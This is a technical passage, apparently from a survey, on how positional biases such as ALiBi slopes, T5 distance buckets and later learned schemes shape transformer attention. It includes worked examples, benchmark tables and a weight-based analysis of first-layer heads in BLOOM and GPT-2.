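Chi and colleagues explain this by the way information can travel through several layers. With a window of w = 100 tokens, each token in the first layer collects information from the 100 most recent tokens. In the second layer, it can attend to a token near the far end of that window, which already holds information from the tokens before it. Each layer extends the reach by another window's length, so the total is about w times the number of layers, or 1,200 tokens for 12 layers.

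This is an upper limit. The actual reach was measured by calculating how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each token's embedding, then counting how many of the most recent tokens account for 99% of the total response.

| Window | Upper limit, 12 layers | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 480 | under 512 |
| 100 | 1,200 | under 512 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 768 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 1,024 |
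| 320 | 3,840 | 1,536 |

The models whose measured reach was under the training length of 512 tokens are also the ones whose perplexity stayed flat. Increasing the training length to 1,024 for the model with a window of 160 removed the failure, and its perplexity was then 6.2 at every length. A longer training length helped less with a very gentle set of ALiBi slopes. With a training length of 2,048 tokens, perplexity no longer exploded, but it still rose from 4.4 at 2,048 tokens to 6.2 at 4,096.

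ALiBi with its usual slopes had a measured reach of 2,048 tokens, but the test text was only that long, so the true reach could be longer. Chi and colleagues got better evidence from a generation test in which they discarded the keys and values of all but the latest 2,048 tokens. On texts of 8,192 tokens, the perplexity was 5.59, compared with 5.58 when the model kept all keys and values, so attending directly to older tokens helped very little. The model could still have used information from those tokens, because the remaining keys and values were computed from a residual stream that earlier layers had already updated.

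A slope limits how far one head in one layer can attend. A head with a steep slope in layer 10 attends to nearby positions, but the residual streams at those positions may contain information from hundreds of tokens back.

### Weights that become exactly zero

In practice, a soft window also cuts off completely at some distance, because computers can't store arbitrarily small numbers. Softmax code subtracts the highest logit in the row before taking exponentials, which keeps them from getting too large. If a key's logit is far enough below the highest one, its exponential is too small for the number format and its weight becomes exactly zero, which is called underflow. Schröder and colleagues point out that ALiBi guarantees underflow at a large enough distance, since its penalty keeps growing with distance while the content term doesn't. They call a head blind beyond the distance where underflow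 starts.

With equal content terms, they put this distance at 124 tokens for the steepest head of BLOOM-560M and 22,358 for the gentlest. These figures follow from a threshold of −87.34, not the threshold of about −92.18 that they state for bfloat16, which would give roughly 130 and 23,600. The appendix lists −87.34 as the point below which numbers lose precision, while the exponential only becomes zero at −92.19 in bfloat16 and −103.28 in the 32-bit format. Some hardware rounds the imprecise numbers to zero as well, and there −87.34 is the right threshold. The difference is about 5% of the distance, so it doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

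For a query 2,048 tokens into the text, Schröder and colleagues calculate that 36.6% of the weights across all 16 heads have underflowed, all of them in the nine steepest heads. The 36.6% figure also fits a limit of −87.34. In the steepest head, 88.3% of all query-key pairs in a text of 2,048 tokens are beyond the limit. The model computes these scores and then discards them, which a hard window would avoid.

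They then measured the share of zero weights in three trained models, BLOOM-560M, Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-7B, on English web documents of up to 8,192 tokens. The measured curves looked very similar to the calculated one, so the slopes alone are a good guide to which weights are zero in a trained model. The comparison is a weak test of how large the content terms are, because a content advantage of 10 nats moves the limit of the steepest head by only 14 tokens.

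Schröder and colleagues list limits of 10 and 2,000 tokens for MPT and attribute them to clamping in its code. These figures are harder to interpret, because MPT's slopes alone would give limits of 104 and 22,358 tokens, and clamping that sets a floor for the bias should raise those limits by delaying underflow.

Underflow does not appear to do any harm. Perplexity in the three models rose very slowly at first and then jumped at around 3,000 tokens, one and a half times the training length, but the jumps showed no apparent connection with the share of zero weights. This is expected, because a weight of 10^−38 changes the head's output no more than a weight of zero does.

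Schröder and colleagues suggest that the damage may happen in training, where a tiny weight still passes on a small gradient and a zero passes on none. They didn't test this, and it doesn't seem very likely. A weight a changes with its logit at a rate of about a(1 − a), so a weight of 10^−38 passes on a gradient of about 10^−38. A steep head therefore loses the ability to learn from distant tokens well before their weights reach zero.

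### Which slopes help a model find something

Perplexity mostly reflects nearby text, so Schröder and colleagues also tested whether models could find a specific item. In the passkey test, the prompt contains a pass phrase twice, then a few simple filler sentences repeated many times, and finally a request for the phrase. The needle test puts one sentence with a secret code somewhere in an ordinary document. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against distance, so a score of 1 means the model was right at every distance.

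| Model | Passkey, up to 2,048 tokens | Passkey, 2,048 to 4,096 | Needle, up to 2,048 | Needle, 2,048 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| MPT-7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

All three models had a training length of 2,048 tokens, and all did much worse beyond it. They differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't show what the slopes contribute.

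Schröder and colleagues trained small models with 148 million parameters, 30 layers and 9 heads per layer. They trained every model on the same 20 billion tokens of educational web text, in the same order, and each score is the average of three runs. They chose the slopes by the distance at which underflow should begin. This distance is between 128 and 512 tokens for the steep set, 2,048 and 4,096 for the safe set, 16 and 4,096 for the wide set, and 32 and 8,192 for the explicit set. The slopes in the table follow from these distances and the underflow threshold of −87.34.

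| Slope set | Slopes | Passkey, up to 2,048 | Passkey, beyond | Needle, up to 2,048 | Needle, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.68 to 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Safe | 0.043 to 0.021 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Wide | 5.5 to 0.021 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Explicit | 2.7 to 0.011 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Usual ALiBi | 0.71 to 0.0039 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
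| Usual slopes, log distance | 0.71 to 0.0039 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Rotary | none | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The steep model is good evidence that a model can reach distant tokens through several layers. Even in its head with the gentlest slope, the bias penalizes a phrase 1,000 tokens back by about 170 nats, so no head can attend to it directly. If the model had always succeeded up to 512 tokens and always failed beyond that, its first score would be 0.25. It scored 0.84, so it must often have passed the phrase along from layer to layer. This may be easier with filler than with ordinary text, because the positions in between have little other information to carry.

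On the needle test, the usual slopes scored at least 0.20 higher than the other linear sets within the training length, well above the typical variation of 0.02 to 0.06 between runs. The passkey differences are less reliable, because scores for some of the sets varied by 0.1 to 0.2 between runs. The slopes made little difference on standard language-model benchmarks, where even the steep model scored only 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points below the usual slopes in each group of tasks.

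Avoiding underflow therefore doesn't explain the needle scores. The safe set has no underflow within the training length, yet it does much worse than the usual slopes, which underflow a lot. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the heads with the gentlest slopes do the retrieval. The usual set has three heads with slopes of 0.016 or less, the explicit set has one, and the other linear sets have none. Their conclusion is plausible because, in the gentlest head, the bias lowers the attention logit of a needle 1,000 tokens back by only 3.9 nats with the usual slopes, compared with 11 for the explicit set and 21 for the safe set.

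The log-distance runs replace the distance d in the bias with log(d + 1), so the kernel becomes (d + 1)^(−m), which falls much more slowly. Even for the steepest head, the penalty is only 3.3 nats at distance 100 and 5.4 at distance 2,048. The passkey score beyond the training length rose from 0.08 to 0.77, by far the largest improvement in the study. The kernel's sum is infinite for all these slopes, so the condition in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* can't be necessary for finding information at long range.

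On the needle test, however, the log model scored only 0.41, below the steep set, even though all of its heads have a weak penalty at long range, so gentle heads alone are evidently not enough. The test may also need heads that concentrate on nearby tokens, and the log model has none. Another possible reason is that real documents contain many more plausible distractors than the filler does, and a flat kernel does little to suppress them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

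Schröder and colleagues highlight the combination of log distance with clamping, which stops the bias from falling below −87. This combination scored 0.79 on the same passkey test. But with log distance the bias never gets close to −87 in these texts, so the clamping has no effect and the whole gain comes from the logarithm. Log distance makes ordinary prediction slightly worse, with a loss on held-out text of 2.883 nats per token, compared with 2.846 for the usual slopes.

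Schröder and colleagues compared whole models that differ in most or all of their slopes, rather than testing the role of gentle heads individually. They don't report how much individual heads attended to the needle or what happens without those heads. Switching off the three gentlest heads in each layer of the usual model, and then three steeper ones for comparison, would be a more direct test.

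## T5's distance buckets and other learned biases

T5 learns its biases during training, so an analyst has to look them up in the trained model, whereas ALiBi's slopes are known in advance. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gave each head only 32 biases. The distance between query and key determines which one the model adds to the attention logit.

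### From distance to bucket

T5 has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the input text, and its tokens can attend to tokens on both sides. The decoder produces the output, and a causal mask limits its self-attention to the tokens produced so far. Both stacks sort distances into 32 buckets, with a maximum distance of 128.

In the decoder, each distance from 0 to 15 has its own bucket, numbered like the distance. From 16 on, a bucket covers a range of distances. The reference code in Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library, computes its number as

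16 + ⌊16 × log(d / 16) / log(128 / 16)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and any result above 31 becomes 31. For a distance of 20, d/16 is 1.25 and the ratio of the logarithms is 0.107. Multiplying by 16 gives 1.7, which rounds down to 1, so the bucket is 17. For a distance of 64, the ratio is 2/3, which gives 10.67 and bucket 26. Working through the other distances in the same way gives this list.

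| Bucket | Distances | Bucket | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16–18 | 24 | 46–51 |
| 17 | 19–20 | 25 | 52–58 |
| 18 | 21–23 | 26 | 59–66 |
| 19 | 24–26 | 27 | 67–76 |
| 20 | 27–30 | 28 | 77–86 |
| 21 | 31–34 | 29 | 87–98 |
| 22 | 35–39 | 30 | 99–112 |
| 23 | 40–45 | 31 | 113 and above |

Raffel and colleagues set the threshold at 128, beyond which all keys share one bias, but their formula already reaches the last bucket at a distance of 113.

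The encoder splits its buckets by direction. Buckets 0 to 15 are for the query's own token and the keys before it, and buckets 16 to 31 are for the keys after it. This leaves only eight exact buckets per direction, for distances 0 to 7. Distances 8 to 11 share the next bucket, and distances of 91 or more share the last. The encoder never uses bucket 16, because no key after the query can be at distance 0, so that bucket's value is meaningless.

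The difference between the encoder and decoder is easy to get wrong in code. MindNLP, a library with its own copy of the T5 code, splits the buckets by direction only in the encoder. The bias function in TransformerLens (2025) splits them in both. In a decoder, that function assigns distance 20 to bucket 10, which holds the value learned for distance 10, and every key at distance 91 or more gets the value for distance 15.

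The maximum distance is also configurable. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates T5's buckets with a maximum of 1,024, which would make the decoder's last bucket start at 790. Taking both settings from the model's configuration is safest.

### Reading the table

The standard T5 model has 12 layers in each stack and 12 heads in each layer, according to *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024). The encoder and decoder each have a bias table of 12 heads × 32 buckets = 384 numbers. Raffel and colleagues shared each table across all layers of its stack for efficiency. The encoder's 144 heads therefore have only 12 different bias profiles, and head 5, for example, has the same profile in the first layer as in the last.

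In most transformers, a head's number is arbitrary, because swapping two heads in a layer along with their matrices doesn't change the layer's output. In T5, the number determines the head's position bias. Two heads with the same number in different layers share a bias but can still behave very differently, since each has its own QK circuit. Suppose the shared bias favours distance 1 over distance 20 by 3 nats. If the content terms for the two keys differ by at most 1 nat in one layer, the closer key always gets more attention there. In another layer, where they differ by up to 10 nats, content can reverse the order.

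Sharing also affects experiments. In TransformerLens, the user is supposed to compute the biases once and pass them to each layer. Setting a head's entries in the table to zero therefore removes the bias from that head in every layer. To test a single layer, an analyst has to change the attention logits in that layer.

Unlike ALiBi's bias, a T5 profile doesn't have to fall with distance. It can peak at distance 1 or favour the keys furthest away. In the decoder, it can single out any exact distance up to 15, which is useful for a head that copies from a fixed number of tokens back. Beyond that, it can only favour a range of distances, such as 59 to 66.

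Two keys in the same bucket get the same bias, so the bias cancels from their log-odds. For example, keys 150 and 900 tokens before the query share a bucket, so any difference in their attention comes entirely from the content term. In deeper layers, though, the content term may itself contain position information.

Because the last bucket can cover so many keys, a head whose bias looks strongly local on a plot can still put a large share of its attention on distant keys. A decoder query with 512 keys, counting its own token, has 399 of them in bucket 31. Suppose the bias there is 5 nats lower than at distance 0 and all content terms are equal. Each key in bucket 31 then gets only 0.7% as much attention as the query's own token, but together they get 2.7 times as much as that token.

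Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Scalar Embedding of Relative Positions in Attention Models* (AAAI 2021), interpret the table as a probability distribution over distances. They show that the biases, once exponentiated and rescaled to sum to one, can serve as the prior probability that a head should attend to each distance, before any information about the tokens is included. The content terms update this prior, and the attention weights are the resulting posterior.

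This is the same algebra as multiplying the kernel by the exponential of the content term. Calling the profile a prior is useful but can mislead, because the proof relies on a distribution over texts that is built from the head's own content terms and that real text doesn't follow. Even under that distribution, the result needs an extra condition at distance 0, where query and key come from the same token. The prior describes where a head attends when all content terms are equal, which may be far from its average attention on real text.

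### Long texts

T5's last bucket has no upper limit, so the model has a bias value for every distance, however long the text. Press and colleagues tested a T5-style bias in a language model trained on 512 tokens at a time, and found that its perplexity kept improving with up to 600 extra tokens. With sinusoidal embeddings, the improvement stopped after about 20. But training with the T5 bias was at least twice as slow, which removed the benefit of training on short texts. The slowdown depends a lot on software and hardware, and in another benchmark they cite, it was only 8.7%.

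Chi, Fan and Rudnicky (2023), in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation*, tested much longer inputs on Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took 512 tokens as its training length. The model found a passkey in about 15,000 tokens of filler every time. This is possible because the bias treats all distant keys alike, so only content determines which of them get more attention.

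On a harder test, the model had to find the value that belonged to one of several hundred keys. Its accuracy fell from 96% with 200 lines of text to 26% with 680. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1, which sharpens the attention, raised accuracy at 680 lines to 62%. Anyone analyzing such a model has to divide the biases by the temperature too. At a temperature of 0.8, a difference of 4 nats in the table becomes 5 nats in the softmax.

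### Comparing the bias with content

T5 adds the bias to the plain dot product, without the usual division by the square root of the vectors' dimension. This is visible in the formula in *CLED* and explicit in the study notes on the website 1Cademy. Other descriptions include the division, such as Li's survey and *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), which uses T5's buckets in a new text encoder.

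Scaling T5's dot products, which the model itself does not do, can make position look much more important than it is. Suppose the bias table favours a close key over a distant one by 4 nats, while the distant key's dot product with the query is larger by 8. In T5, the distant key comes out 4 nats ahead. If the analyst divides the dot products by 8, as is normal for 64-dimensional vectors, the content advantage shrinks to 1 nat and the close key seems to be 3 nats ahead.

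Since only differences within a row affect the attention, the sign of a bias or a logit has no meaning. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence from a film review, "it has just enough spice to keep it interesting". With "spice" as the query, "interesting" has a negative content score, and the positional bias makes the total positive. They treat this change of sign as significant, but the bias's effect on attention depends on how much it raises "interesting" compared with the other words in the sentence.

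### What trained biases look like

Few published studies examine T5's own tables. In the same study of Flan-T5-XL, Chi and colleagues plotted the biases of two encoder heads. Head 1 favours nearby tokens, while head 27 suppresses them and favours distant ones. The encoder layers share a table, so each profile applies to the head with that number in every layer. Head 27 shows that training does produce a profile that no ALiBi slope allows, but two heads are too few to show how common such profiles are.

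Wu and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and plotted one head for each. In the translation model, the head had learned to distinguish between distances. The other model, which had one layer of eight heads, had to tell which of two random processes had generated a sequence of zeros and ones. The plotted head's bias was flat, and they conclude that T5's method failed to learn the difference between positions.

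This contradicts the paper's own results, in which the model with the T5 bias got 80.8% of the sequences right, compared with 54.9% for a model with no position information. Some of the other seven heads must therefore have learned a profile that isn't flat.

In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) trained models on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their bias was simpler than T5's, with one value for each exact distance up to a limit of 2, 4 or 6 tokens and a single value for all longer distances. Each layer also had its own biases, so heads with the same number in different layers did not share them.

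One of their most accurate models has 64 self-attention heads, and they list 14 that focus strongly on one relative position, six in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Most of the 14 are local, favouring a position within the limit, while some other heads strongly favour the shared value for distant tokens. The causal mask prevents the eight decoder heads from attending forward. The paper's text doesn't specify which encoder heads attend forward.

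Chaabouni and colleagues' plots probably understate how much attention goes to distant tokens. The softmax that turns each profile into percentages counts the shared value only once, although that value applies to every token beyond the limit. On one test, the learned bias scored 43.0% and a hard cutoff scored 33.6%. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that the learned bias did better because it can attend to more distant tokens, but each score has a standard error of 9.5 points, so it isn't clear that the learned bias did better.

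The clearest division into types comes from ALBERT, a text encoder that uses absolute position embeddings rather than an additive bias. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) replaced every word embedding in the first layer with the average over the vocabulary and calculated the remaining attention logits. Each head's logits depended almost entirely on the distance between query and key, so they could plot them as a profile.

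Some heads favour the previous token, some the next, some several tokens on either side, and others show little or no preference. Wennberg and Henter fitted a learned bias called TISA to these profiles, and report that similar patterns appeared quickly when they trained models from scratch with only TISA. But averaging the word embeddings removes any interaction between a particular word and its position, so the ALBERT profiles describe only part of what those heads do with position.

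Together, these studies make it likely that T5's encoder also has backward-looking, forward-looking and flat heads, but none of them counts the heads of each type in a released T5 model. Counting them would be easy, since it requires only the few hundred numbers in the tables.

### Formulas instead of a table

Later schemes replace T5's table with a formula, which can give different biases to distances that T5 puts in one bucket. For circuit analysis, the most important difference between these formulas is what they depend on. TISA and *KERPLE* (2022) use only the distance. AT5, Wu and colleagues' proposed improvement on T5, also uses the length of the text. FIRE, from *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023), uses the position of the query, and the *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses the tokens themselves.

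In the table below, i is the query's position, j is the key's position, and d = i − j is the distance, which is negative for keys after the query. The sum for the Forgetting Transformer runs over every token after the key, up to and including the query.

| Scheme | Number added to the logit | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | table entry for the bucket of d | distance |
| TISA | Σ a_s exp(−w_s (d − c_s)²) | distance |
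| KERPLE, logarithmic | −r₁ log(1 + r₂ d) | distance |
| KERPLE, power | −r₁ d^r₂ | distance |
| AT5, for one direction | g(1 − exp(−γd / n)) | distance and text length n |
| FIRE | f(log(cd + 1) / log(c max(L, i) + 1)) | distance and query position |
| Forgetting Transformer | Σ log f_t, for t from j + 1 to i | tokens after the key, up to the query |

#### TISA and KERPLE

TISA builds a head's profile from a few bell-shaped bumps, each with a learned height a, width setting w and centre c. A positive bump favours the previous token if it is centred on 1 and the next token if it is centred on −1. A negative bump centred on 0 suppresses nearby tokens. All bumps fade to zero at long range, so distant keys get nearly the same bias, as in T5. With five bumps per head, 12 heads and 12 layers, TISA has 2,160 parameters. Each layer has its own, so the analyst has to read a separate set of profiles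 for each layer.

Wennberg and Henter also tested how well TISA could replace ALBERT's own position information. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ALBERT scored 83.8%. Without usable position information, it scored 78.8%, and adding TISA raised this to 81.6%. TISA, whose bias depends only on distance, thus recovered a little over half of the loss. This may understate what TISA can do, because they had not pre-trained the model with it.

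KERPLE's bias has two learned positive parameters per head, r₁ and r₂. ALiBi is the power version with r₂ fixed at 1. The logarithmic version with r₂ = 1 is the bias from Schröder and colleagues' log-distance models, except that KERPLE learns r₁. When both parameters are 1, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 nats at distance 100 and 6.9 at distance 1,000.

KERPLE gives the analyst a very short description of each head and a way to tell distant keys apart, but it loses much of T5's flexibility. Its bias always falls with distance, so no head can use it to favour distance 1 over distance 0 or to produce a profile like that of head 27 in Flan-T5-XL. The KERPLE paper leaves non-monotonic biases to future work.

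#### AT5 and FIRE

In AT5, γ is a learned number and g is a small neural network. Wu and colleagues wanted neighbouring distances to have related biases, whereas T5 learns the value of each bucket independently. AT5 did somewhat better than T5 on most of their tasks. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, its exact-match score was 72.1% against T5's 71.3%. The division by n is a drawback for an analyst because the same distance can have a different bias in a longer text, so a plot of the profile is valid for only one text length.

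FIRE has a similar drawback. Its c and L are learned, and f is again a small network. For queries up to position L, the denominator is constant and the bias depends only on distance. Beyond L, the bias profile stretches as the query's position increases.

Suppose c is 1, L is 100 and a head's bias peaks at distance 10 for a query at position 100. For a query at position 1,000, the same peak is at a distance of about 35. The bias doesn't depend on the tokens, so the analyst can still calculate it without running the model. But one profile no longer describes a head at every query position, and a head that attends to a fixed distance early in a text may not do so later.

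#### The Forgetting Transformer

The Forgetting Transformer computes a forget gate f_t between 0 and 1 for each token. The gate is sigmoid(w · x_t + b), where x_t is the token's vector at the input to the layer, and each head learns its own w and b. The bias for a key is the sum of the logarithms of the gates between that key and the query. If every gate equals exp(−m), each token contributes −m and the result is ALiBi with slope m. The paper reports that token-dependent gates work better than ALiBi's fixed ones.

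In kernel form, the bias multiplies a key's unnormalised attention weight by the product of the gates. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) describes this as selective exponential decay. Suppose most tokens have a gate of 0.99 and a full stop has a gate of 0.1. The score of a key 20 tokens back then falls by 0.2 nats if no full stop follows the key, and by 2.5 nats if one does. The distance is the same in both cases, so a table of biases indexed by distance cannot describe this head.

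The bias is still a separate term, and the QK circuit is still a single matrix. In the first layer, x_t depends only on the token, so each token in the vocabulary has one fixed gate per head. An analyst can list the gates for all 50,000 tokens and calculate the bias for any text by addition. The difference in bias between two keys depends only on the tokens after the earlier key, up to and including the later one. This difference is the same for every later query, as in ALiBi. In T5 it can change with the query's position, because the keys move into other distance buckets as the query gets farther away.

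In deeper layers, x_t also contains information from other tokens, so the gate of a full stop can vary with its context. The analyst then has to run the model on a text to find the bias.

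## Reading a first-layer head from its weights

In the first layer of an ALiBi or T5 model, content and position separate exactly. The model adds no position vector to the embeddings, and no earlier layer has mixed other tokens into the residual stream. Layer normalisation works on one position at a time, so its output here also depends only on the token. The content term is therefore a fixed number for each pair of tokens, in any text and at any distance. A table of these numbers, together with the head's slope in ALiBi or its 32 bucket values in T5, determines the head's attention on any text.

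### The first layer of BLOOM, step by step

The model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), describes the architecture, and the code in Hugging Face's *PyTorch BLOOM model* (2022) has the same steps in the same order. For one head of BLOOM-560M, they are:

1. Look up the token's embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. Apply the embedding layer norm. It subtracts the mean of the 1,024 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each one by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.
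3. Apply the first layer's input layer norm, which does the same with its own gains and biases. Call the result u.
4. Compute the query W_Q u + b_Q and the key W_K u + b_K, with 64 numbers each.
5. Take the dot product of a query and a key and divide it by 8, the square root of 64.
6. Subtract the slope times the distance.

Only the last step uses position. In vLLM, a library for running language models, BLOOM's attention function receives the position numbers and immediately deletes them, with the comment "Unused".

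Step 2 is unusual. The BLOOM team added it because it made training more stable in preliminary experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model, although it also made models worse at zero-shot tasks. The second normalisation doesn't make the first redundant, because the learned gains and biases in between change the vector, so skipping step 2 gives the wrong table.

The biases in step 4 add three terms to the QK circuit. Leaving out the scaling, the dot product for query token s and key token t is

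u_sᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K u_t + b_Qᵀ W_K u_t + u_sᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ b_K

The last two terms are the same for every key in the row, so they cancel in the softmax and the key bias has no effect on attention. The second term depends only on the key, and shifts attention towards certain tokens whatever the query is.

BLOOM's weight files are also easy to misread. They store the query, key and value matrices of a layer as one matrix with 3,072 rows, ordered by head, so the first 192 rows are the query, key and value rows of the first head. The first 1,024 rows contain all the rows for the first five heads and the query rows of the sixth, not the queries of all 16 heads. vLLM has to rearrange the matrix when it loads the model.

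The slopes need care only in the largest model, because its 112 heads per layer aren't a power of two. In the Hugging Face code, head 64 has a slope of 1/256 and head 112 has a slope of 0.0163.

### The size and rank of the table

The BLOOM paper gives a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens plus 200 reserved ones. The total of 250,880 matches the default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The model card reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023) lists 3,596,615,680 embedding parameters for vectors of 14,336 numbers, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the same total.

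One head's table therefore has 250,880² entries, or about 62.9 billion. At two bytes per entry, it would take 126 gigabytes, and BLOOM-560M has 16 such tables in its first layer. But an analyst doesn't need to store them, because each entry is the dot product of a 64-number query and a 64-number key. A head's queries and keys for the whole vocabulary come to 32.1 million numbers, 1,960 times fewer than the table, and the analyst can compute any row from them.

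The table also has rank at most 64, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 rows, and a head's preferences for different pairs of tokens can't all vary independently. This limit comes from the width of the head, which follows from the sizes given in the BLOOM paper.

| Model | Heads per layer | Head width and maximum rank |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 16 | 64 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 16 | 96 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 16 | 128 |
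| BLOOM-3B | 32 | 80 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 32 | 128 |
| BLOOM | 112 | 128 |

### A vocabulary of three tokens

The whole computation fits on a page for a model with three tokens, four-dimensional embeddings and a head of width 1. The layer norms have gains of 1 and biases of 0, so the second normalisation changes nothing. The query weights are (−0.5, 0.5, −1, 0) with a bias of 1, and the key weights are (1.5, 0.5, 1, 0) with no bias.

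| Token | Embedding | After normalisation | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 5, 1, 5, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 2 |
| dog | 0, 4, 4, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |

The query weights give 0 for "dog", so its query of 1 comes from the bias. Multiplying each query by each key gives the token-pair table. The scaling factor is 1 because the head has width 1.

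| Query | Key "the" | Key "cat" | Key "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| cat | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All three rows are multiples of one another, which is what a rank of 1 means. The "dog" row has the same content terms as the first example of a head without position, in the text "the cat the dog". With a slope of 0.5, the attention row for "dog" is now:

| Key | Distance | Content term | Bias | Logit | Attention weight |
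|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.102 |
| cat | 2 | 2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.455 |
| the | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.276 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

The closer "the" gets 2.72 times as much attention as the other one, whereas without the bias the two get equal attention. We can calculate the head's attention on any other text made of these three words using the same numbers from the model.

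### What the table says about every text

An analyst can compare the rows of the table by measuring each score relative to that of the query's own token, which is always among the keys, at distance 0. In the "dog" row of the toy table, "cat" scores 2 nats higher than "dog". Dividing by the slope gives 4 tokens, the distance at which "cat" gets as much attention as the query's own "dog". For "the", the distance is 2 tokens. An analyst can calculate this for every pair of tokens in a real first-layer head.

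The earlier limit on distant attention assumed a range for the content terms. The table gives the actual range for each row, which makes the limit a guarantee. For example, if a row in the steepest head of BLOOM-560M spans 20 nats, everything 36 or more tokens back gets less than 1% of the attention, even in a text written to draw the head's attention as far back as possible.

### The same job with absolute embeddings

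GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding before the first layer, then normalises the sum. In the toy model, adding the position vector (4, 4, 0, 0) to "cat" gives (9, 5, 5, 1). The standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.83, so the part of the normalised vector that comes from "cat" shrinks to 71% of its former size. The token also affects the size of the position part. Subtracting the mean from the position vector gives (2, 2, −2, −2), and normalisation scales these entries to ±0.71 for "cat" but ±0.67 for "the".

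An exact description of the first layer therefore needs a separate input vector for every combination of token and position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes about 51 million vectors. BLOOM's vocabulary is five times as large, but it has only 250,880 different inputs, one per token.

Analysts can still learn a lot from GPT-2's weights. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), which fully accounts for normalisation, finds that nearby tokens get more attention in GPT-2's first layer whatever the input token is. In a rotary model, normalisation doesn't mix token and position in the first layer, but the analyst needs a separate token-pair table for each distance.

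### Splitting GPT-2's attention into a kernel and content

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate the two in a model with absolute embeddings. The main analysis covers GPT-2 Small. Gibson also ran experiments on Pythia and TinyStories models, but not on any model with ALiBi or a T5 bias.

The method starts by fixing the query's position n and writing the key of token t at position i as a sum:

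key(i) ≈ E(n, t) + P(n, i)

E is the key that the token would have at the query's position. P is the difference between the position vectors at i and n, multiplied by the key matrix and divided by a typical length that doesn't depend on the token. Taking the dot product with the query and then the exponential gives one factor for position and one for content, as in a model with an additive bias. Gibson's positional kernel is the position factor, rescaled so that each row sums to one.

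To check the split, Gibson compared the approximate attention patterns with the real ones on 100 web texts. The total variation distance between them was typically 0.05, so the approximation puts 5% of the attention on the wrong positions. The approximation works because GPT-2's token and position vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and the length of the position vectors changes slowly.

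Each first-layer head either attends locally, spreads its attention evenly over the text, or has a kernel that decays slowly. The kernels depend mostly on distance and only weakly on the query token. An earlier post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, describes six heads that share an exponential decay over about 50 tokens. If the kernel falls by a factor of e over that distance, the decay corresponds to an ALiBi slope of 0.02. Training seems to have given these heads roughly the kernel that ALiBi builds in.

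### Treating the row sum as a constant

The softmax denominator remains after the split. Gibson argues that it is nearly constant in heads with a broad kernel and weak content preferences, because it is then an average over many tokens. Gibson assumes that the earlier tokens are independent draws from one distribution, so the variance of the denominator is the variance of a single token's content factor times the sum of the squared kernel weights. That sum is small when the kernel is broad.

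For ALiBi, this sum has a simple formula. In a long text, the variation in the earlier tokens' total contribution to the denominator, relative to its mean, is √tanh(m/2) times that of a single token's content factor, where m is the head's slope. This ratio is 0.58 for the steepest slope in a 16-head layer, 0.125 for a slope of 0.031 and 0.044 for the gentlest. The analyst can therefore tell in advance from the slopes which heads have a kernel broad enough for Gibson's method, but still has to check in the table that their content preferences are weak.

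The denominators vary more in real text than they would if tokens were drawn independently. Gibson measured them on 1,000 web texts, with "the" as the query token in the middle of the context. They clustered around a common value, with the most variation in heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads give extra weight to stop words (very common words such as "the") to different degrees, so their denominators depend on how many stop words a text contains. Computer code, which has few, produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

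Gibson then took the denominators from a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words and used them for all other texts. Only this step needs data. Another post, *Positional kernels of attention heads*, says the method cannot work from the weights alone because it needs some information about the texts the model will see.

### The neurons it found

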